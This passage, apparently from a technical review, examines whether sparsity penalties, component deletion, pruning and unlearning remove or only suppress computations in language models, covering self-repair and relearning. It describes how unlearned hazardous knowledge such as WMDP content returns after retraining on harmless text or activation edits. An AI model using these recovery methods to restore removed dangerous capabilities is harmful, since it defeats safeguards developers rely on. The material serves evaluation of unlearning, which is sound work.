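The exponent is 0 with one layer, so both pathways learn at the same speed. With four layers it is 1.5, so a pathway in which the feature is ten times stronger learns it about 32 times faster. A small initial advantage can then determine which pathway learns the feature, and the other stops learning once the error is gone.

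In one experiment, the gradient to one four-layer pathway was blocked for 150 epochs. When the block began at epoch 0, the other pathway learned every feature. When it began at epoch 400, the other pathway gained only the features that neither had learned yet, and a block starting at epoch 750 made almost no difference. The block is a gradient mask, not a penalty, and the result confirms in a deeper network the two-weight example's prediction about masks.

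Another of their experiments is closer to fine-tuning. A three-layer network learned to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table built from ten independent patterns, and then of a table built from five. When 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were visible, long training on the first table left the network with more than five patterns, and it filled in the second table less accurately. With 4,000 entries, it always ended up with five patterns, however long it had trained on the first table. The new data therefore removed the old structure without any penalty, but only when there were enough visible entries to rule it out.

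It's hard to say exactly when a critical period ends. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, trained the classifier ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of each image, then switched to one copy, testing every possible switch point in a 200-epoch run. They judged that the extra copies were no longer worth the extra computation by epoch 24, although switching at around epoch 60 produced slightly better models. To find the end of the period in a single run, they track the angle between the current and initial weights and look for where its growth levels off.

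The network can still change, though. In one test, Fukase and colleagues cut the data to 1% after the critical period. Restoring the full augmented set for the last epoch alone raised accuracy by up to 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. They did not test weight decay.

These studies are a poor guide to what a penalty would do to a pretrained language model. Golatkar and colleagues, and Fukase and colleagues, measured accuracy on new images in small vision models, so a late penalty could have removed redundant circuits without affecting their results. Finding out whether a late penalty changes a computation requires examining the computation directly. Kleinman and colleagues did track individual features, but in networks far simpler than a transformer.

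### Sparse attention in finished models

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this with language models that had already finished pretraining. Normally, each of a transformer's attention heads gives every earlier token at least a little weight. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each of these links. If a head gives a pair of tokens the score qᵢ·kⱼ, the gate is open with probability

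σ(qᵢ·kⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−qᵢ·kⱼ))

A gate with a score of 3 opens about 95% of the time, and one with a score of −5 opens less than 1% of the time. A closed gate sets its link to exactly zero. The penalty is the sum of the gates' probabilities of opening, which equals the expected number of open links. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce what is in effect an L0 penalty.

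The usual difficulty with a penalty is choosing its strength. Draye and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss and let training find the fewest links that respect it. The model minimizes

expected number of links + λ(loss − target)

while a separate update adjusts λ. If the loss rises above the target, λ grows and accuracy counts for more. If it falls below, λ shrinks and the pressure on the links increases. They also added a KL penalty towards the original model, which made training more stable.

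After 1.2 million training steps, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention links. Its target loss was 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B used 0.44% of its links after 400,000 steps of LoRA training, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25 originally. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo-7B kept most of its performance on standard tests.

The circuits also shrank. In one task, GPT-2 is given a string of letters, then the same string without its last letter, and must predict the missing letter. It took 61 attention heads to account for 90% of the original model's preference for the right letter, but only 9 in the sparse model. Those 9 showed the clean pattern of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Across the tasks tested, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4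 to 97 times fewer links.

This is close to what the redundant case predicts. The penalty removed duplicate parts, while the limit on the loss preserved the copying that the task needed. But the model also moved part of the work elsewhere, so the sparse circuit isn't simply the old one with pieces missing. On two other tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after the penalty. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

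It is less clear what happened to the parts that dropped out. Adding the same constant to all of a token's scores changes the gates but not the attention weights that softmax produces. A head could therefore be suppressed by lowering every score equally, which would close nearly all its gates but preserve its old attention pattern and the weights that act on it. A head that stays closed also gets no gradient through its output, so only weight decay would shrink those weights. If the optimizer applied weight decay as a separate step, the GPT-2 settings would have left them at about half their original size. Forcing all the gates open in the finished model would be a quick way to test whether the old heads still work.

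### Models trained sparse from the start

Draye and colleagues leave open whether sparsity during pretraining would produce different or simpler circuits. The closest comparison is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which made the weights sparse instead of the attention. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights they allowed during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

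On 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit that determines whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to follow by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

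Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of equally capable dense ones. For existing dense models, they suggest training a sparse model alongside, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations. In a small test, they changed how the sparse model represented the quotation mark and translated that change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. This method only helps to explain the dense model and doesn't change its weights.

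Making weights sparse after training may not simplify the computation. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and then fine-tuned it. The remaining weights split more cleanly into groups, but the circuits for recognizing individual classes grew slightly. They took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the main pruned models. Zhang also cites work by Yan and colleagues that did find smaller circuits after rewriting pretrained weights as sparse factors.

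Timing alone can't account for the difference between Gao's result and Zhang's, because one study used language and the other images, Gao and colleagues removed far more of the weights, and Zhang removed them all at once without any penalty. Even a model trained sparse from the start may depend on structure that forms early. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) reports that in small networks retrained with most weights deleted, the places where features ended up were already closer to those features at the start. A proper test would impose the same final sparsity on the same model at several points during pretraining and after it, then compare circuits at equal loss.

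Circuit size is an unreliable measure. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, then applied the same search to a nonsense task in which the model had to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search assembled a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun, even though the model never used this ability. Draye and colleagues ranked heads one at a time instead of searching for the best combination, which makes this sort of error less likely.

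### Choosing a penalty and checking what it did

If the developer needs to keep the old computation itself, a mask or a strong anchor on its weights makes sense. If only the behaviour matters, a KL penalty preserves it while letting a structural penalty reorganize the underlying computation. To remove duplicates, the structural penalty should depend on the number of parts, as the L0 penalty does, or apply only to the pathway the developer wants to remove.

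These structural penalties remove whichever computations reduce the penalty most for the smallest increase in loss, whether those computations are dangerous or useful. If an unwanted computation still lowers the loss on the training data, a penalty strong enough to remove it will probably do a lot of other damage first, so the developer has to change the objective instead.

A limit on the loss, like the one Draye and colleagues used, is a sensible way to set the penalty's strength, but it can hide damage to rare abilities. Suppose a computation matters for one token in a thousand. Losing it could add 5 to the loss on each of those tokens, cutting the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 150, but raise the average loss by only 0.005. Developers should separately test the rare abilities they care about.

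A penalty may also shrink its target without reducing the target's effect on the network's output. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, ax) and the next layer multiplies this by b. Dividing a by ten and multiplying b by ten leaves the result unchanged, so a penalty on a alone can make a much smaller without changing what the network computes. Normalization can also cancel the shrinkage, even if the later weights stay the same. Barez and colleagues describe an activation function, the softmax linear unit, that shrinks all but the most active neurons in a layer. The shrunken neurons still carried many mixed features, and a later normalization step amplified them again.

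Several checks can catch this:

1. Delete what is left of the target. If the behaviour changes, the model was still using it. In the redundant case, an engineer who stopped the penalty after 100 time units would see the output drop by about 30%.
2. Scale the target back up to its original size. If the old behaviour returns, the penalty only suppressed it.
3. Switch off the penalty and continue training. In the independent case with λ = 1, w₂ starts at 0.5 and closes half of the gap to its old value every 0.7 time units. In the redundant case it stays wherever the penalty left it, because the loss gives it no reason to grow. Regrowth is therefore a sign of suppression, but its absence proves nothing without a relearning test.
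4. When comparing circuits, keep normalization from amplifying the parts that remain. Drori found much larger circuits after fixing the normalization scales at their original values. Without a similar limit, Zhang found, the pruned models' circuits looked smaller than they were.

As with other late constraints, these checks need a control fine-tuned without the penalty. Zhang's control had circuits 0.24 percentage points larger than the original's, so fine-tuning alone accounted for part of the growth. Circuits can also shrink without a sparsity penalty. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed the circuit that matches verbs to their subjects through the pretraining of Pythia models. The number of neurons the circuit relied on generally fell, even after performance had stopped improving, and levelled off about halfway through training. In two runs with sudden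 spikes in loss, the number rose substantially instead.

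## Deleting components and retraining

Deleting a component removes it completely, whereas a penalty may leave part of its target in place. The rest of the network may still take over the component's function, sometimes only after further training and sometimes immediately, without any change to the weights.

### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

In a transformer, each token has a running list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Before each read, layer normalization rescales the list x to

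γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, while γ and β are learned weights. Developers include this step because it stabilizes training. An engineer can merge everything except the division by σ into the neighbouring weights. That division makes models harder to interpret because each component's effect depends on everything else in the stream.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a constant, its average over some sample text. This is a reasonable approximation because σ varies little across most tokens. It is much larger for the first token of a text and the end-of-text marker, so Heimersheim gave these a separate constant until near the end of the process.

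The altered model doesn't work without fine-tuning. Even with fine-tuning, replacing every σ at once broke it permanently, and the loss stayed far above its normal value of about 3, either exceeding 20 by a wide margin or becoming undefined. This is probably because normalization corrects errors of scale before they reach the next layer. If each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers made the stream 10% too large and nothing corrected it, the stream would end up at about three times its correct size.

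Heimersheim therefore removed the normalization in stages, with some fine-tuning after each. The first removals were from the feed-forward layers, followed by the queries and keys of the attention layers (which decide where attention goes) and then the values (which carry the information). The final normalization before the output was removed last. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 after a removal and then came back down. In one run, Heimersheim removed all but the final normalization in a single step, and the loss never fell below 3.1, compared with 3.00 in the best run.

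Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2. An early version of their procedure worked only on the smallest model, so they added a penalty to the loss:

λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

They measured σ just before the final normalization and averaged it over ordinary tokens to get σ̂. The penalty pushes all tokens towards the same scale, so that a constant fits them better. As a control, they fine-tuned a copy of each model for just as long with its normalization intact. The table gives the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

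| Model | Updates | Original | Fine-tuned, normalization kept | Fine-tuned, normalization removed | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Every model without normalization did better than the original, but the extra training on OpenWebText also helped the control models, which kept normalization, so the improvement isn't evidence that normalization had been doing harm. GPT-2 XL's loss was 0.025 higher without normalization than in the control, so it gave the right token about 2.5% less probability on average.

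Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but the gap stayed about the same. Heimersheim's best 1,200-update run on GPT-2 Small had a gap of only 0.034, so the removal schedule may matter more than the length of training afterwards. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) fades the normalization out gradually instead of switching it off layer by layer. Its losses were in the same range, even though it kept the final normalization to fix the overall scale.

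### What the removal changed

Without normalization, GPT-2 XL did very badly on a few sequences from the Pile, a more varied collection of text. Its average loss there was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model, but the median was almost unchanged, at 1.09 compared with 1.01. Those few sequences caused nearly all of the increase because the model was extremely confident in wrong predictions. The problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters.

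The models without normalization were also generally overconfident, and "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer help explain why. These neurons raise or lower the scores of all next tokens about equally, which by itself doesn't change the probabilities. But a large output from them increases σ, and dividing by a larger σ brings the scores closer together, so the model becomes less certain. Removing normalization makes σ a constant, so the neurons can no longer reduce the model's certainty this way.

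In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of the three main confidence neurons raised the loss. After normalization was removed, ablating them had no effect. Fine-tuning with normalization intact also weakened them, though less. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons in all versions of the model, so removing normalization had suppressed the neurons without eliminating them. Restoring normalization would be a simple way to test whether they still work.

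The division by σ that Heimersheim and Baroni and colleagues removed stores no facts or grammar. The weights that do store them remained and needed only modest adjustment. The same seems to be true of positional encodings, which give the attention layers information about tokens' relative positions. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that brief further training restored a model's abilities after all its positional encodings were removed. The model could then also handle texts longer than any it had trained on. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), removing the encodings raised the loss of a 120-billion-parameter model by about 0.12, and the loss recovered quickly. Dividing by σ and encoding positions both help a model learn, but the trained model can largely do without them.

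These results are therefore weak evidence about deleting knowledge or habits. To remove either, a developer has to delete weights that encode it, and other weights may encode it too.

### Self-repair without training

In the two-weight example, deleting w₂ halved the output until retraining raised w₁. A transformer can recover part of the lost output before any retraining, in the same forward pass. This is called self-repair, or the hydra effect.

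In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, they could calculate each layer's direct contribution to the logit, or score, of the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with the same layer's output on a different prompt.

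Knocking out a layer often lowered the answer's logit by less than that layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost whatever they needed from it. Knocking out attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers also lowered the top answer's logit less than before. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss.

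One earlier explanation was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might cause it to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't a necessary cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

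self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from normalization. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor was s before and s′ after, and no other component responds, then

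change in the logit = (s/s′ − 1) × old logit + (s/s′) × change in the head's contribution

If the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's contribution on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication. This mechanism can't operate in GPT-2 models without normalization.

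Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also ends the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. So a developer could hardly list them all in advance and delete them.

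### Backups or counterweights

Researchers disagree about whether self-repair depends on spare components. The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads raise the logit of "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) deleted all three, and the logit lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead dropped by a further 0.57.

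Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on when something fails. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found the one or two neurons that contributed most to judging a statement true or false. They then turned that signal down gradually instead of deleting it. With λ = 1 for the intact signal, 0 for none and −1 for the opposite signal, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to

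a + γλ

where a and γ are constants for that component. A backup that switched on only after a failure would show a bend at some point instead of a straight line. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights, because they push against the signal even in the intact model, and weakening the signal releases them.

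The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsehood, so their search could have missed a different kind of backup. The difference between a counterweight and a dormant backup affects how one looks for substitutes, because an intact model's weights give some indication of how strong a counterweight is, whereas Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until something else fails.

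Larger models may repair themselves less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the Mary and John task, deleting heads whose direct contribution was 0.5 logits in each case. The 410-million-parameter model lost nothing, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38. In the smaller model, certain heads normally lowered the right answer's score by about 1.1 logits, so there was a lot of suppression to release when other heads were deleted. In the larger model, they lowered it by only 0.2. The larger model still had backups. In a related test where the deleted contribution was 0.85, preventing the backups from responding raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88.

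This evidence comes from a single task. Size can't be the only factor, because McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning may also matter. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover head in GPT-2 grew during fine-tuning on the task, but describes this as an initial investigation.

### Relearning a deleted concept

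Self-repair leaves the weights unchanged. If training continues after a deletion, the remaining weights can also learn the missing function.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organizations. They ranked the neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data.

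Place names had been most concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most concentrated two layers earlier. The neurons that came to respond to them had tended to respond to related words before. One originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes it responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and by the eighth it responded to "Bronze" again as well. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency.

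It is unclear how much of the old concept survived the deletion, because the retraining data labelled the place names and the experiment had no naive model with the same neurons deleted for comparison.

The ranking of neurons is also questionable. In DistilGPT2, deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The supposed place-name neurons seem to have mattered less to the task than random ones.

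### Pruning and retraining in current models

Companies routinely delete parts of language models to make them cheaper to run. They prune attention heads, neurons or whole layers and then retrain, often by distillation, in which the pruned model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. They aim to keep every ability, so their results show how much of the damage retraining can undo.

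Retraining can recover nearly all of the performance lost to moderate deletions. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) reports that LLaMA-7B scored 59.76% on commonsense questions after losing 20% of its structure and being repaired, compared with 59.99% for the original. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a released family of models that Mistral made from a larger one by repeated pruning and distillation, with the larger model as the teacher.

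Larger deletions can do lasting damage, particularly to reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a Llama 3.1 model that had half of its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. The pruned model kept only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test. Later rounds of instruction tuning may recover more of the lost performance.

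A pruned model can also fail to recover because the retraining was weak. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) temporarily enlarges the added weights that learn from the original model, then merges them into a compact form. With half of the model pruned, this method scored up to 8.4 points higher on reasoning than other recovery methods. A developer who sees poor recovery may therefore conclude that a function is gone when the model just lacked the capacity to relearn it.

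A pruned model may also score poorly without having lost the knowledge being tested. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B by increasing amounts. At 30% pruning, its score for following instructions had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41. Its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests fell more gradually, and at 50% pruning was still over half the original. Salim and colleagues suspect that the model gave many wrong answers because it could no longer respond in the expected form. In their tests on a smaller Llama model, retraining on general instructions helped slightly more than retraining on mathematics, even for mathematics problems.

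Retraining a pruned model on harmless instruction data might therefore bring back some of a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove. Distillation from the original model is even riskier if the training text touches on the unwanted subject, because the original model still has that ability.

### Finding the substitute

Deletion guarantees only that the part has gone. To find out whether something else now performs its function, a developer can do the following:

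1. Compare the part's direct contribution before the deletion with the fall in the output. A much smaller fall means that other components are compensating. This also works for damage short of deletion. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the output by only 0.54.
2. Hold the remaining components at the outputs they had before the deletion, one group at a time. If performance falls further, that group was compensating. Freezing the normalization scale separately shows how much of the repair came from rescaling.
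3. Delete each remaining component in turn, both with the original part present and with it gone, and rank the components by how much their importance grows. This is the conditional co-ablation of Gong and colleagues. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed three unrelated heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on starting from the right part.
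4. After any retraining, search every layer again for the function, since it may have moved. Draye and colleagues' sparse attention also shifted work to different heads.
5. Retrain one copy without any examples of the function, to see whether it returns anyway. If it doesn't, run a relearning test in which the naive model has the same part missing.
6. Run these checks on the model that will be released, since a smaller one may compensate differently.

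If these checks find a substitute, the developer can delete that too, but retraining may produce another. Lo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to keep editing a model throughout retraining to stop a concept from returning. A behaviour is easier to delete if developers confine it to one part of the model from the beginning, as Ward and colleagues did with their forget adapter.

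## Training a model to unlearn knowledge

To delete a component, a developer has to know where the unwanted computation is. Unlearning avoids this requirement by training the model on examples of the unwanted knowledge, with a loss that falls as the model gets worse at them. Its stated purpose is to remove knowledge, and researchers have tested it harder than any other constraint imposed after pretraining. Most of the methods only suppress knowledge, although a few published since 2025 do much better in these tests.

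### The objectives

An unlearning run uses two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set is a sample of what the model should keep. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give the usual loss as a weighted sum:

a × (forget loss) + b × (retain loss)

The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent simply reverses ordinary training. If π(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x, the forget loss is the average of

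log π(x)

Training can make a text x less likely by lowering log π(x), the log-probability the model assigns to it. But log π(x) has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing it down just as hard, and a long run can severely damage the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes this by comparing the model with its original version, π₀. Its forget loss is the average of

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

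where σ is the S-shaped function that also controlled the attention gates in Draye and colleagues' method. At the start, NPO pushes log π(x) down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push fades as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is down to 22% of its initial strength once the text is a billion times less likely than before. A related method trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

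RMU works on activations instead of outputs. With h(t) for the activations at token t in a chosen layer, the forget loss is the sum of

‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here u is a random direction fixed before training, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The retain loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values. If the training succeeds, later layers receive nearly the same vector for every question about biology, so they can't distinguish between the questions.

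None of these formulas refers to the weights that store the knowledge. Dang and colleagues also found that the direction u hardly matters for forgetting. They tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A random u lowered the score from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. A direction associated with truthful answers lowered it to 28.2% and raised the score on a test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%. They describe the random vector as noise that obscures the model's access to its knowledge, which amounts to suppression.

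### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The relearning test is easiest to interpret when the facts used for retraining are separate from those used for testing. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses this separation in its test of unlearning.

Under a strict definition of removal, a model's weights after unlearning do not depend on the removed fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had lost this fact should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation. In information theory, this means the weights and the founding year should share no mutual information.

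For each subject, Deeb and Roger divided the questions into five parts of 157. They unlearned all five, retrained the model on four of them (T) and tested it on the fifth (V). They chose facts that were as independent as possible, such as the years of different events, so that T would reveal little about V. They also unlearned from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, to make sure they weren't just measuring the loss of one format. Their measure was

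recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was above 88% with all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the model still did well on the forgotten dates after retraining.

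The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the model regained, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 64%, for example, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 39%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the model had regained about 80% of its original accuracy above chance.

Deeb and Roger ran two controls with invented birthdays. A model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so it learned very little about V from T. They also built a model with deliberately hidden knowledge by teaching it the birthdays through the first half of its layers and unlearning them through the second half. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%, so the test can detect hidden facts.

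When an ordinary model learned the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining. That is a reason to distrust benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tunes a model on facts about 200 fictitious authors and then has it unlearn some of them.

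### Recovery through harmless text

Unlearned knowledge can return even when the retraining text contains none of it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) cites a model whose biology score fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Training on five samples from the retain set raised the score back to 62.4%.

Researchers disagree about which harmless text restores forgotten content when a model is retrained on it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that related text works better than unrelated text. In a synthetic test, English text ending in the name "Anthony" brought back the forgotten content every time, a list of English women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, which suggests that topic isn't the only factor. *BLUR*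 (2025), a benchmark that sorts retraining text by relevance, attributes recovery mainly to topic.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their relevance. They point out that *BLUR* gave some sets of text more training updates than others. When each set got the same number of updates and was judged by its best score at any point, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For trivia about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

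Their own experiment used TOFU. A model unlearned ten authors, and the test was whether it could again give their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the test. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

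The questions about the same authors had an average similarity of 0.23 to the test questions, compared with 0.45 for the questions about different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors restored nothing, even though those questions contained the names the model had to produce. Retraining on the different authors quickly brought back forgotten names.

Unlearning seems to have mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is") rather than the names. Retraining on the same phrasing restored both. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, no names returned after 50 steps of unlearning, and the model kept more of its knowledge about other authors. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, though, so sentence form may matter less for facts the model learned in pretraining from many differently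 worded texts.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) describes a broader cause, of which topic and form may both be examples. Unlearning can make "Paris" a less likely answer to "The capital of France is" in many ways, such as removing the fact itself or damaging the model's representation of the word "capital". The update computed to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Much of the apparent forgetting is therefore damage to representations that many facts share, and training on any text that uses those representations can repair them.

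### Restoring knowledge without retraining

Some tests restore knowledge by changing a model's activations but not its weights. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried this on 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on ten image classes, then applied each method to make it forget one class, such as birds.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, to find those specific to the forgotten class. They changed each feature's value in the unlearned model by the formula

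new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

This raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% in at least one layer for 8 of the 12 methods, on both sets of images. For instance, training on random labels had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, and the test restored it to 100%.

However, the test itself may supply the knowledge it is meant to detect, as the donor can in activation stitching. If a feature has the value 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 20. One of the eight methods was to return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it without any bird images, and the test restored that model to as much as 99.6%. Jang and colleagues plausibly conclude that its bird features came from pretraining, but the features they inserted were strong enough to produce a similar result without any from pretraining.

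Only one method, EU-K, showed no restoration. It resets some layers and retrains them. If those layers come after the point where the original model's features are inserted, the result may only mean that they can't use those features, and the earlier layers might still contain the knowledge.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then had them unlearn two of those authors. They had a separate copy unlearn some other authors and recorded how its activations changed. Reversing that change in the first model restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, while random changes of the same size restored far less. The recorded change came from unlearning other authors, so reversing it can't have supplied the missing facts. These figures are upper limits, because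 Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the reversal on the forgotten facts, and the models had learned those facts only through fine-tuning.

The correction came from English questions but also restored some of the knowledge in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Unlearning carried over between languages very unevenly. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in Turkish answered 99% of the Turkish questions correctly before unlearning. Unlearning in Turkish lowered its accuracy on those questions by 95 percentage points, while unlearning in English lowered it by 55 and in Chinese by 17. A developer who makes a model unlearn facts in one language therefore can't assume that users of another have lost access to them.

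### When recovery is not evidence of suppression

Feng and colleagues object that many tests add information to the model. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors in TOFU. Its accuracy improved markedly on unseen questions about the other fictional authors, so the questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. Deeb and Roger's control rules out such guessing for the invented birthdays, but they report no such control for their real facts, because every model they used had already learned those facts.

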